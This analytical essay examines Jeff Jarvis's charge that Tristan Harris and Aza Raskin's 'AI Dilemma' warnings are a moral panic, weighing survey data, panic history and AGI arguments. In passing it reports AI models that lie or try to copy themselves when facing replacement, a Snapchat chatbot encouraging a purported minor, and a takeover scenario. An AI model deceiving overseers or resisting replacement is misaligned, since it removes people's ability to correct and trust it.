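# Jeff Jarvis's Criticism of Tristan Harris and the Center for Humane Technology's AI Warnings

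## What Harris and Raskin warned of, and what Jarvis has said about it

In March 2023, two American critics of the technology industry, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They argued that AI companies were racing to release systems that nobody fully understood, and that those systems could already do catastrophic damage to society. Jeff Jarvis, an American journalist and longtime journalism professor, regards such warnings as moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the actual threat to society.

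Harris was Google's design ethicist, a job in which he worked on how technology should "ethically" steer what people think and do, according to *Tristan Harris*, a profile by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. He and Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against what it calls extractive technology. Many people know them from *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about the harms of social media. Raskin does not oppose AI in general. Since 2017 he has worked on the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to try to decode animal communication, and he told the audience that he had recently used ChatGPT to make himself a Spanish tutor in about 15 minutes.

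Jarvis worked in magazines, including at Time Inc. and Condé Nast, before he began teaching. He is now professor emeritus at the City University of New York's journalism school, with posts at Stony Brook and Montclair State, according to Columbia Journalism Review. He writes the blog BuzzMachine. His books include *What Would Google Do?*, *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (a history of print), and *The Web We Weave* (2024), whose subtitle calls for reclaiming the internet from "Moguls, Misanthropes, and Moral Panic". He also talks about technology for hours most weeks on the TWiT network's podcast *Intelligent Machines* (formerly *This Week in Google*) and on *AI Inside*, a podcast with the journalist Jason Howell.

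Three terms recur in the dispute. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words are missing or come next; ChatGPT runs on one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of mental tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

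### The argument of the talk

The Center for Humane Technology says Harris and Raskin presented *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco on March 9, 2023, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-4. The Center's podcast version, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), came out on March 24, and its media list dates the video April 5. The Center had also shown the slides to heads of institutions and large media organizations in New York and Washington, so the people it most wanted to reach heard the argument before the public did.

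Harris used an analogy to explain how he came to give the talk. He asked the audience to imagine that it is 1944 and Robert Oppenheimer calls from inside the Manhattan Project to say that the world is about to change, that the people in charge are deploying the new technology dangerously, and that he wants their help from outside. Oppenheimer stood for a large number of worried people in the AI industry, and much of the talk depends on them. Harris and Raskin spoke of dozens of phone calls with AI safety specialists, but they did not name most of them, so listeners cannot check what those people said or how typical they were.

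Harris and Raskin argued that a new technology creates responsibilities that no law yet covers. Raskin's example was the mass-produced camera, which prompted Louis Brandeis to work out a right to privacy. If the technology also confers power, they said, it starts a race, and the race ends in tragedy if nobody coordinates it. They gave social media as an example, calling it humanity's "first contact" with AI and arguing that humanity lost.

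Raskin said AI in 2023 differed from the AI that had disappointed people for decades because of the transformer, a design for AI models that researchers introduced in 2017. Until then, he said, computer vision, speech recognition and image generation were separate disciplines with separate textbooks. Transformers learn by predicting the missing or next piece of a sequence, and the method works on almost anything researchers can arrange as a sequence, including words, patches of an image, slivers of sound, brain scans and DNA. An improvement made for one kind of data could now carry over to the rest. Harris added that researchers who used to make gains of two or three percent in their own fields were now all improving the same technology. The pair called the new systems "Gollems", after the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life, though Harris said he did not mean they had minds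 or goals of their own.

Harris and Raskin then presented demonstrations. Researchers had used AI to reconstruct what a person was looking at from a brain scan, and to determine how many people were in a room, and in what postures, from Wi-Fi signals alone. Raskin had pasted code from an email server into GPT and got back a working program to exploit its flaws. Another system could continue a person's voice after hearing three seconds of it. Raskin described an obvious fraud, in which a caller records a child's voice and uses it to ask the parents for a social security number. He said that within a week of their thinking of it, scammers were doing it.

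The talk's claims about surprising abilities need the most care. Raskin showed that models failed at arithmetic until they passed a certain size, and then could do it. A model trained to answer questions only in English began answering them in Persian. He also reported that GPT had no theory of mind (the ability to model what someone else is thinking) in 2018, but had that of a seven-year-old by January 2022 and nearly that of a nine-year-old by that November. Researchers, he said, had noticed this only the month before the talk. He did not describe the test behind these ages, and a program's score on a test designed for children may not mean the same thing as a child's. Harris also claimed that there was no research on aligning such systems over the longer term. That was an overstatement, and it seems inconsistent with his later figure of one safety researcher for every thirty people building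 AI.

Raskin then argued that AI can speed up its own improvement. Models had begun to generate and select their own training data, and one had learned to rewrite a quarter of the programs it was given so that they ran 2.5 times faster. He said that "nukes don't make stronger nukes", but AI makes stronger AI. To show that even specialists underestimate the pace of progress, he cited a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters expected AI to reach 52% on competition mathematics in four years. It passed 50% in less than one. This was a large miss, though on only one of the contest's questions.

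Harris warned of automated hacking, blackmail and revenge porn on a huge scale, tailored extremist narratives, scams, and what he called "reality collapse". Raskin added "AlphaPersuade", a hypothetical system that would learn persuasion by playing against itself, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go. He said existing technology could produce it. He also predicted that 2024 would be "the last human election", by which he meant that people would still stand for office, but whoever had the most computing power would win. He allowed that something like this had arguably begun with the message-testing of 2012 and 2016.

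All of this was more pressing because companies were moving quickly. Harris said Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months. Microsoft was building its chatbot into the Windows 11 taskbar. Snapchat had put one at the top of its users' lists of friends, and Raskin tested it by posing as a 13-year-old who was about to go away with a man 18 years older. The chatbot responded encouragingly and suggested candles and music for first-time sex. This one staged conversation shows that Snapchat had released the product without a safeguard most people would have expected, though it doesn't show how often such exchanges happened.

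Harris and Raskin used nuclear weapons as a comparison for both the danger of AI and the remedy. Harris pointed out that only nine countries have the bomb and that governments signed test ban treaties, and he likened the public release of AI to testing bombs above ground. He also recalled *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched, and the live panel discussion that followed it. Raskin wanted a similar televised discussion among the heads of the AI labs, safety experts and civic figures. Harris conceded that AI would be much harder to contain, because a bomb needs uranium, while AI is more like calculus, available to anyone.

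Harris and Raskin wanted to slow the public deployment of large language models "selectively", and Harris said this did not mean stopping research or not building AI. They wanted developers to have to show that a system was safe before release, as makers of drugs and aircraft do, instead of the public having to prove it dangerous. Raskin also passed on proposals that companies verify who gets access to a new model and pay for the damage if one leaks and someone misuses it. Harris answered the objection that the United States would then lose to China by saying that reckless deployment weakens a democracy from within, and that slower public releases would slow China down as well. Raskin's reason for the latter was that Chinese developers often follow closely behind American ones, and openly released American models help them catch up.

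### Where an AGI takeover comes in

Critics of AI alarm often aim at the idea that a superhuman system will escape control and kill everyone. Raskin described that scenario early in the talk, in which AI outgrows human intelligence, begins to improve itself and carries out a badly worded wish to the letter. He called it "a significant and real concern" and also "not what we're here to talk about". Harris repeated the exclusion later. (In the same breath he said that they had not been talking about chatbots or deepfakes, which they plainly had.)

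So although the scenario is formally outside the argument, it is part of the presentation. Near the beginning and again near the end, Harris gave a survey figure on how many AI researchers see a serious chance of human extinction, and the Center put the same figure first among its takeaways for the podcast. A listener could easily conclude that extinction was the subject. A critic who shows that fear of extinction is overblown has answered the talk's framing but has not yet addressed voice fraud, automated hacking or the chatbot on Snapchat. Still, Harris and Raskin chose to open with that number, so they can hardly complain when critics respond to it.

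### The record of Jarvis's objections

Jarvis is not known to have mentioned Harris, Raskin, the Center or the talk. He may well have done so, given how many hours he has spent on podcasts since March 2023. His documented statements are more general, and only some of them concern AI.

*This Week in Google* was on the air throughout the weeks when the talk was spreading. The topics listed for TWiT's *This Week in Google 709* (2023), published on March 30, include the open letter in which Elon Musk and others called for a pause in AI development. That list has no item on Harris, and neither do the lists for TWiT's *Full Throttle Democracy* (2023), from April 12, and TWiT's *P for Prevaricate* (2023), from April 19. These lists are weak evidence, since the hosts of a show that runs to nearly three hours mention plenty of people who are not on them.

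On April 5, the day the Center's video appeared, Jarvis did speak at some length about moral panic over social media, according to TWiT's *This Week in Google 710, Transcript* (2023). Utah had just passed laws restricting minors' use of social media. Jarvis called the idea that it lay behind teenagers' troubles "ridiculous" and the latest in a line of panics over novels, comic books, rock lyrics and video games. He said that, as the father of a daughter not long out of her teens, he knew that "the lunchroom is enough to ruin anybody's life". He cited a 2022 Pew survey in which most teenagers said that social media gave them a space for connection, creativity and support.

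Jarvis's fellow panelists did not fully agree with him. Glenn Fleishman, a technology journalist, shared his amusement at old headlines about reading ruining the young, but insisted that many social networks "are terrible" and asked how anyone could regulate companies that would not restrain themselves. Jarvis answered that children need somewhere to escape their parents, and that he and Fleishman had met on social media. Ant Pruitt objected that just as many surveys point the other way. No one mentioned Harris in the exchange, although the view Jarvis was attacking is close to the one that made Harris famous.

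A year later, an April 2024 episode of TWiT's *This Week in Google* had the phrase "Panic-as-a-Business" in its subtitle. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* had already used nearly the same phrase about Harris. It gives him and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superhuman AI to destroy humanity, as examples of "AI Panic as a Business", and it is harshest about people who sell panic. On the podcast, "Panic-as-a-Business is Expanding" was one item in a list of topics to discuss, and the list does not show what Jarvis thought of it.

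He has given such critics a platform. In AI Inside's *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, he and Howell interviewed Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. She argued that some AI safety organizations spread fear through questionable surveys and influence over the media, with hundreds of millions of dollars from funders tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The episode's summary presents these as her findings, and hosting her does not mean that Jarvis agrees with everything she says.

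Jarvis states his position on AI alarm most plainly in *The Web We Weave*. According to Kirkus Reviews, he believes that the internet, social media and AI are all targets of a moral panic that distorts their real effects. The reviewer lists politicians, pundits and "dissenting technologists" among those who spread it. Harris, a former Google employee who turned against the industry's methods, fits the last description very well, but the phrase is the reviewer's and does not name him.

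In late March 2026 Harris had a new film to promote, *The AI Doc*. In a conversation that the Center for Humane Technology published that week, Raskin said that he and Harris had wanted an AI equivalent of *The Day After* ever since "The AI Dilemma". Howell and Jarvis listed no item on the film in their March and April episodes, but they did list a segment in which Jarvis set out his principles under the heading "Technology does not belong to the technologists", a view that Harris would probably endorse.

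Jarvis comes closest to addressing the talk's reasoning in an interview with the World Economic Forum at its AI Governance Summit, where his theme was that nobody can yet know where the internet and AI will take us. Harris and Raskin start from a similar uncertainty. They argue that engineers do not know what their models can do, so the models should stay out of mass-market products until someone has shown that they are safe. Jarvis draws nearly the opposite lesson, at least for the web. The publisher's description of his *The Web We Weave* warns that the controls sought by the press and "panicked politicians" could ruin the web before people have finished building it. If he would say the same of large language models, then he and Harris disagree partly about whether releasing a technology too early or restricting it too early would be harder to undo, a question that calling the other side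 panicked does not settle.

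## Whether the AI warnings are a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted when two teenage subcultures, the mods and the rockers, scuffled in seaside towns in 1964. Cohen described a moral panic as a period when people come to see some condition or group as a threat to society's values, newspapers portray it in stereotypes, and editors, politicians and clergy rush to condemn it. Cohen acknowledged that the teenagers had fought and broken windows, but the newspapers greatly exaggerated the trouble.

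Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, also sociologists, turned the idea into five criteria in *Moral Panics* (1994). The public must show heightened concern about a group's behavior, hostility toward that group, and fairly wide agreement that the threat is real (consensus). The fear must also exceed the danger (disproportion) and be volatile, flaring up suddenly and often fading just as fast.

Alarm about AI fits these criteria unevenly. Concern is widespread, and the hostility is aimed at AI companies, though such rich firms are unusual folk devils. Volatility fits badly because the alarm has lasted. More than three and a half years after "The AI Dilemma", Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, agreed with Politico that "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates" had united against AI companies in that November's midterm elections. Disproportion matters most, because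 a fear can be widespread, hostile and sudden and still be correct.

### Jarvis's argument

Jarvis has made his case in blog posts, interviews and testimony rather than in one place. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. New media have repeatedly met with exaggerated fear.
2. Journalists spread that fear, partly because new media compete with them.
3. The alarm about AI follows the same pattern.
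4. AGI is "bullshit", so the danger that the loudest alarmists describe is unreal.

Radio is his best-documented example. In *Journalism and AI*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Jarvis (2024) recounted how newspaper publishers fought it. They threatened to stop printing program listings, and in 1933 they got broadcasters to sign the Biltmore Agreement, which limited radio to two news updates a day, without advertising, and barred commentators from discussing an event for twelve hours. Publishers also warned that radio endangered democracy. Jarvis finds the same "sacred rhetoric" in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI.

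Jarvis gives a longer list in his November 2023 post *Artificial general bullshit*, where he says that too much coverage of AI amounts to moral panic, like earlier panics over the telegraph, talkies, radio, television and video games. There is good evidence for much of this. Magid (2024), in *They Built What?!*, describes Victorian fears that the telegraph would reduce leisure time and overstimulate the mind, and cites a 1941 study that judged more than half of several hundred children severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Jarvis told an interviewer for the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* that people at first did not trust print at all, since anybody could print a pamphlet.

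The dismissal of AGI comes from the same November 2023 post, in which Jarvis used the word "bullshit" for both the claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was building AGI and the "AI doomerism" of its board members. He added that people should take AI's impact and safety seriously. In ConnectSafely's *How to Dodge Techno and Moral Panics* (2024), Jarvis attributed warnings by people who build AI that it might destroy humanity to ego, marketing and a bid for rules that would keep smaller competitors out. That may be a fair account of Altman, but it doesn't fit Harris well, because he has no AI model to sell.

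### What the earlier panics can show

Some critics of AI alarm rely heavily on the historical record. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people have panicked like this before and been wrong every time, citing the famine and overpopulation scares of the 1960s and 1970s.

A run of false alarms is a good reason to doubt the next one, but five false alarms rule out little. Suppose that all five alarms on Jarvis's list were completely false. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough formula for estimating a probability from a few cases, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. With no true alarms in five, that gives a 1/7 chance, or about 14 percent, that the next alarm is true. This number is only a crude guide, since it treats the AI alarm as the same kind of case as the alarm over the talkies. Still, a 14 percent chance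 of serious damage to society would justify a lot of concern.

The list is also biased, because people who compile past panics pick fears that look silly now. Even some of those fears were partly justified. Introducing a 2020 interview with Harris, the podcast host Robert Wiblin and his producer pointed out that historians think the printing press probably set off religious wars, and that radio, one of Jarvis's examples, helped Hitler and Stalin keep power.

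Some alarms look false only because people acted on them. Before 2000, programmers worried that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Little went wrong, and Magid suggests that this may be partly because the fuss led people to fix most systems in time. Past warnings of human extinction would also all look false today, whatever the odds were at the time, because nobody would be around to record one that came true.

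Defenders of the warnings can also cite track records against the skeptics. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, contrasts critics who spent a decade calling AI a con or predicting that it would stop improving with a small group whose strange forecasts kept coming true. This is a fair point about judgment, and a better comparison than AI with comic books, because both groups were forecasting the same technology. But the small group earned its record by predicting how fast AI would improve, and it has no record yet on predicting catastrophe.

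Harris addressed the question of moral panic before he turned to AI. In Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris's *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (2020), Wiblin asked him how to tell it from justified concern. Harris agreed that people should be skeptical of alarm about new media, but he argued that many of the old critiques "were actually accurate" even though total catastrophe did not follow. He said that television, for example, did isolate people at home. He thought social media differed in scale, because small design choices now affected three billion people, so society needed to be far more sensitive to side effects. He also proposed asking whether the people who make a product let their own children use it, and said that most of the technology executives he knew did not.

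This is only a partial answer. Harris is right that a technology can do lasting harm without ending civilization, and that people get used to losses and stop counting them. But people could have said "this time the scale is different" about print, radio and television, and it would have been true each time. His test relies on what he knows about his own acquaintances, and executives can be as prone to panic as other parents. Neither the claim about scale nor the test provides a way to measure the danger.

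The claim about journalists' motives has a similar limit. In an essay for the German magazine Stern, Jarvis wrote that AI "devalues writing and robs writers of their special status", and that this partly explains hostile coverage. He is probably right, but a journalist who resents AI companies can still report a true story about them. Journalists also disagreed about "The AI Dilemma", and some of them wrote the sharpest attacks on it.

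### The extinction survey

Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggested that researchers look for disproportion in the figures that alarmed people cite. If the numbers are wildly exaggerated, the fear probably is too. Harris and Raskin relied most on the statistic that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. They repeated it that March in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in which the three asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing.

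The figure comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It contacted 4,271 people from two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17 percent) replied. Nirit Weiss-Blatt went through the anonymized data for the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She found that only 149 people had answered a question about the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another 162 had answered a version about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. She also cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had noted that just 81 people gave an answer of 10 percent or more.

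Those 81 people must have answered the question about losing control of AI. AI Impacts reported a median of 5 percent for the general question, so at least 75 of its 149 respondents said 5 percent or less, and at most 74 could have said 10 percent or more. The question about losing control had a median of 10 percent, and 81 is exactly half of its 162 respondents. "Half" is therefore accurate for that question but too high for the general one. The two medians are also odd together, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version, but a gap like that suggests that many were guessing. Katja Grace, who led the survey, conceded on a podcast that such results can be "very noisy".

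The critics also overstate their case a little. AI Impacts put the extinction question to only some of the respondents, but The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* says that only 3 percent of those contacted answered it "at all", which makes it sound as if nearly everyone refused. The sample of 162 is not hopelessly small either, since it would give the true share to within about eight percentage points either way if chance alone had decided who answered.

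The low response rate is a bigger problem, because people who worry about AI may be keener to fill in a survey about it. Suppose half of all 738 people who replied would have said 10 percent or more. The share among everyone contacted would then be about 9 percent if none of the people who ignored the survey would have said the same, and about 91 percent if all of them would have. The true share is surely somewhere in between, but no one can tell where from the survey alone.

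Weiss-Blatt also objects to the survey's backers, because AI Impacts took money from organizations concerned with existential risk and Grace thinks AI may well destroy humanity. The funding and Grace's views are good reasons to check the wording of the questions, but they don't show what the respondents believed.

Grace and colleagues ran a much larger version in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents, and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of those asked gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the question about losing control again produced the highest share. About two thirds of respondents also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The complaint about the small sample therefore no longer applies, and the original figure held up fairly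 well as a description of the researchers who reply to such surveys, though the response rate was still only about 15 percent.

Harris's use of the number is harder to defend than the number itself. The journalist Kara Swisher challenged him on it after a presentation of the talk in New York, and he answered, "Don't trust one survey." Weeks later, according to The Daily Beast, he co-wrote the Times essay that relied on the same survey. The essay's comparison with a plane is also misleading, because engineers who put the risk of a crash at 10 percent would base that figure on test results and accident records, while the researchers had only their opinions.

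A survey of opinions does not measure the danger, so none of this settles whether the fear is disproportionate. But critics need their own estimate of the danger, and they usually don't give one. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said at the 2023 meeting Jarvis attended that he couldn't prove AI won't wipe people out, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves won't attract murderous aliens. The comparison works only if the two risks are about equally remote, which is the point in dispute. Even a 1 percent chance of extinction would mean about 80 million expected deaths. Anyone who calls the fear disproportionate has to argue that the chance is far smaller or explain why this kind of calculation is misleading.

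### Levy, Weiss-Blatt and the word "doomer"

Two other writers have accused Harris by name of spreading panic. Steven Levy of Wired, who saw the New York presentation, responded with "How to Start an AI Panic". Techdirt quotes his summary, in which he agreed that AI needs a thoughtful rollout but found it "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse". This is a reasonable complaint about how the warnings were presented.

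Weiss-Blatt goes further, arguing that Harris and Raskin reused the method of *The Social Dilemma* by portraying a technology as a monster, presenting its harms as established, and leaving out all other possible causes. She thinks the "Gollem" label makes software seem more capable than it is. She also warns against repeating the story that a Google program learned Bengali without training, because Bengali was among the languages it had trained on. This is a good reason to want the details of the talk's similar example about Persian, though it does not refute that example.

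Weiss-Blatt's case is weaker when she turns to Harris himself. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook* she lists seven marks of an AI doomer, one of them borrowed from Adam Thierer, and says Harris meets them all. One is inventing scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, and another is saying that AI must be stopped. But Harris and Raskin explicitly set the takeover scenario aside and said they did not want to stop AI development. The problems she says people should worry about instead include deepfakes and cybersecurity, both of which were in the talk.

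Jarvis now uses "doomer" differently. His November 2026 glossary objects to a Politico headline that called the winners of the midterms "AI doomers". He reserves the word for "AI cultists" who say their own technology could doom humankind and they should therefore have unfettered control over it. Harris does not build AI models and wants the companies to have less freedom, so he seems to fall outside this definition. Jarvis has also conceded much of the main complaint in "The AI Dilemma". After his Senate appearance, he wrote that AI companies "rushed their services to market without sufficient research about impact and harm".

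### Whether AGI is a fantasy

Whether AI is powerful is a different question from whether it is harmful, and people who talk of panic tend to conflate the two. *VET* (Morris, 2026) sorts claims about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory, and examines "AI Denial" as a narrative alongside hype and doom. Jarvis's dismissal of AGI is mostly a claim about effectiveness and trajectory, so evidence about what AI can do is directly relevant to it.

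He gives his reasons in *Rethinking intelligence*, one of his *Posts about artificial intelligence*, where he writes "AGI, or BS for short". He relies on a paper by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and three co-authors, who argue that human intelligence is not general either, because each person is good at some things and hopeless at others. They also argue that a system with finite energy will do better by learning a finite set of tasks than by trying to learn infinitely many. Jarvis likes the idea that developers could then limit what a specialized system does, and he agrees with LeCun that even intelligent machines have "plugs to pull".

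This is a decent argument about what developers should aim for, but a much weaker reason not to worry. The range of human mental tasks is large but not infinite, so a system could match people across all of it without being "general" in the sense that LeCun attacks. A system with a much narrower range can also be dangerous, for example if it can break into a hospital's computers.

Progress since 2023 has also weakened the skeptics' case. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this length was about an hour for the best model of the time and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. One participant at the 2023 meeting had wrongly suggested that large language models might prove to be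 a parlor trick. However, METR's tasks are largely software work, and a model that fails half of them is not reliable. The trend makes it much harder to dismiss AGI as a fantasy, but it doesn't show whether such a system would turn on people, or whether they could stop it if it did.

Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of AI hype, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI already does harm and poses many real risks, but he regards end-of-the-world talk as an absurd distraction that has made matters worse. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had told the television host Anderson Cooper that humanity might be gone within five years. Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks, and thought some of what he said was true and some of it speculative.

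Someone can therefore disagree with Jarvis about AGI without expecting extinction, or dismiss extinction and still take most of the talk's warnings seriously. LeCun's point about pulling the plug is less reassuring than it sounds, because people would first have to notice that something was wrong. Even then, switching off a system that thousands of businesses depend on would disrupt them.

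## The overlap with Harris's criticism of social media

Harris presents his warning about AI as a continuation of his warning about social media. When someone scrolls through TikTok, he said in "The AI Dilemma", a program calculates which video is most likely to keep that person watching. He counted such programs as AI, which is why the talk described social media as "first contact" with AI. Harris and Raskin called these programs "curation AI", because they choose among things that people have made, and called ChatGPT and similar programs "creation AI".

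Harris blamed the AI that curates social media feeds for problems including addiction, shorter attention spans, polarization and the "breakdown of democracy". Social media companies were in a race for attention, and Raskin thought that tackling addiction or disinformation without ending that race was "whack-a-mole". Both also believed that society had acted too late, because elections, journalism and teenagers' friendships already depended on the platforms. They wanted rules for AI before people came to depend on it in the same way.

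Harris has since made the comparison more forcefully. In his TED talk *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, Harris (2025) called the outcome of social media "a totally preventable societal catastrophe". He distinguished the "possible" of a technology, what it could do for people, from the "probable", what its makers' incentives will lead to. A year later, he said on Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense* that "literally everything that we said was going to happen happened", but immediately softened this to getting the direction right (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He also admitted a mistake: at an effective altruism conference in about 2015, the attention people gave to AI had frustrated him because he thought social media was the runaway AI that mattered.

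The history of social media doesn't support parts of Harris's current argument. His TED talk cites AI models that lie, or try to copy themselves, when they learn that developers are about to replace them. No feed algorithm did anything like that, so this evidence has to be judged separately. The incentives differ too. In a November 2025 interview, The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), Harris said that AI companies are racing to automate all mental work, and that chatbots are not their real goal. A race for economic and military power may well make companies careless, but it differs from social media companies' race for attention.

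### *The Social Dilemma* and its critics

*The Social Dilemma* came out in September 2020, and 38 million households watched it in the first 28 days. It combines interviews with former technology employees and a drama about a teenager named Ben whose apps build an increasingly accurate model of him.

Reviewers on the right and the left both called the film *The Social Dilemma* moral panic. Soave's review for the libertarian magazine Reason, also titled *The Social Dilemma* (2020), objected that the film treats nearly everyone as a helpless puppet of Facebook and Google. *No, Social Media Isn’t Destroying Civilization* (2020), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, found the film clear-sighted about some of the ways platforms manipulate people but criticized it for leaving out capital. The film also gives little time to the other side. According to a Hoover Institution review, only one person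 in it doubts that manipulation by social media is new.

A more useful criticism concerns cause and effect. In the drama, the son agrees to stay off his phone, breaks the deal when a notification arrives, and ends up scrolling miserably. *The Social Dilemma is a Great Conversation Starter*, from the Psychology of Technology Institute, points out that bad news about his social life upset him, and that he might have been just as upset to hear it some other way. The British magazine The Psychologist made a weaker criticism, questioning the speakers' expertise because Harris and several others had only undergraduate degrees. An engineer can know what his employer asked him to maximize without having a doctorate, but he needs data to know how it affected users.

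Harris replied to critics of the film in his December 2020 interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that the film focused on harms because everyone already knew the benefits, and that platforms could keep those benefits, such as cancer support groups, without automated recommendations. He also thought advertising was "not that persuasive overall", though critics had taken him to mean that advertisements are irresistible. He objected to a business model that rewards platforms for getting better every year at predicting and steering what their users do.

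Some viewers had checked the film's claim that YouTube recommended flat-Earth videos to people who searched for the moon landing, and found that it didn't. Harris said that it used to, until YouTube cut recommendations of conspiracy theories and similar material by 70 to 80 percent. He asked why YouTube would do that if there had been no problem. YouTube may have been responding to bad publicity, but the cut does show that it had been recommending such material.

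He also cited internal Facebook research, leaked to the Wall Street Journal, which found that 64 percent of the times people joined extremist groups, they did so through Facebook's own recommendations. The figure doesn't show how many of them would have found such a group anyway. Wiblin had raised roughly this objection, arguing that conspiracy theorists could have built their own websites. Harris answered that a website has to attract visitors, whereas Facebook picked out likely recruits automatically. For example, he said, members of a mothers' group about homemade baby food were recommended anti-vaccine groups. This is his best reply because it identifies a specific design decision that researchers can test.

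His worst reply was that people should "zoom out and blur your eyes". He compared social media to climate change, where separate studies of coral, glaciers and insects turned out to have a common cause. He also argued that studies of any one month go out of date quickly because the algorithms keep changing. The second point is fair. But climate scientists identified the common cause by measuring carefully, and people who look only at the overall pattern can't tell whether social media caused a trend or merely coincided with it.

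### Jarvis's counter-argument

In *The Web We Weave*, Jarvis blames people for racism, division and ignorance, which he writes "are not the fault of the technology", in a passage quoted in Christianity Today's review, *The Internet’s Sins Are Our Sins. But It Shouldn’t Escape All Blame* (2024). The internet is often "merely a conduit" for them. He calls some of the internet's best-known critics "moral entrepreneurs" and "paternalistic prigs". The review names Jean Twenge, Nicholas Carr and Jonathan Haidt, who argues that smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health. It does not mention Harris, and it is unclear whether the book does.

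Jarvis concedes much of what Harris says about incentives. He describes the internet's business model as "seducing and tricking people into diverting their attention from more important matters", a line that would fit in *The Social Dilemma*. They differ more over the remedy. Jarvis hopes that companies and users will negotiate voluntary "covenants" about how to behave. Harris suggested to Wiblin that Congress could ban large platforms from relying on micro-targeted advertising and make them charge for subscriptions, with a subsidized basic version for people who can't pay.

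In her review of the book, technology journalist Wendy Grossman wrote that Jarvis says little about how design decisions affect behavior. The developers of Mastodon, a social network, left out the option to quote and comment on someone else's post because they believed it encouraged abuse and pile-ons. If they were right, people's own failings can't fully explain online abuse, since the same people behave better or worse depending on a network's features.

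Jarvis extended his argument to AI in *Demote the doomsters* (2024), a blog post about a paper in Science on extreme risks from AI. The paper's 25 authors did not include Harris, but they did include Yuval Noah Harari, who had written the New York Times essay with Harris and Raskin. Jarvis put Harari's name in parentheses with a question mark. In the post, Jarvis relies on three ideas from the study of media and technology without explaining them.

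Jarvis accuses the Science paper of technological determinism, the belief that a technology, more than the people who use it, determines what happens to society. He does so because the paper concentrates on the machine, although the internet's problems "have everything to do with human misuse". He also sees determinism in the hope it expresses of finding a technical way to align AI with human values.

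The hypodermic theory is the early view that media messages act directly and uniformly on a passive audience, as if by injection. Most media scholars have rejected it, partly because of research in the 1940s by Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues. They followed voters in an Ohio county through a presidential campaign and found that the campaign mostly reinforced what the voters already thought.

The third-person effect is people's tendency to think that media influence others more than themselves. The American sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it in 1983 and illustrated it with a story from the Second World War. Japanese forces dropped leaflets on Iwo Jima telling a unit of Black American troops that this was a white man's war. The unit's white officers withdrew it the next day, though there was no sign that the leaflets had affected the soldiers.

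Jarvis finds both of these ideas in the paper's warning that AI could "gain human trust, acquire resources, and influence key decision-makers". He thinks this credits AI with a "mystical ability" and condescends to the public. The charge of condescension seems a bit unfair, since the warning refers to key decision-makers rather than a gullible public.

The hypodermic charge fits some of Harris's language, such as his image of Facebook holding a "voodoo doll" of every user. The charge of determinism fits less well. Harris does say that no technology is neutral, but he blames a business model that people chose and could change, and he spends much of his TED talk arguing against the idea that the present course of AI is inevitable.

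The third-person effect can even support Harris's argument. People who believe that media sway others more than themselves may be overestimating the effect on others or underestimating the effect on themselves. Harris assumes the latter. He told Wiblin that everyone thinks advertising works only on gullible people, and that he had met doctors and lawyers who had joined cults. Research on the third-person effect is a reason to distrust people's impressions of media influence, including the impression that there is little of it, so only studies that measure the influence can settle how strong it is.

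### Whether the social media warning was right

Harris's AI warning has the same form as his earlier warning about social media, as he insists. To conclude from this that the AI warning is wrong, a critic would have to show that the social media warning was wrong and that chatbots affect people in much the same way as feeds do.

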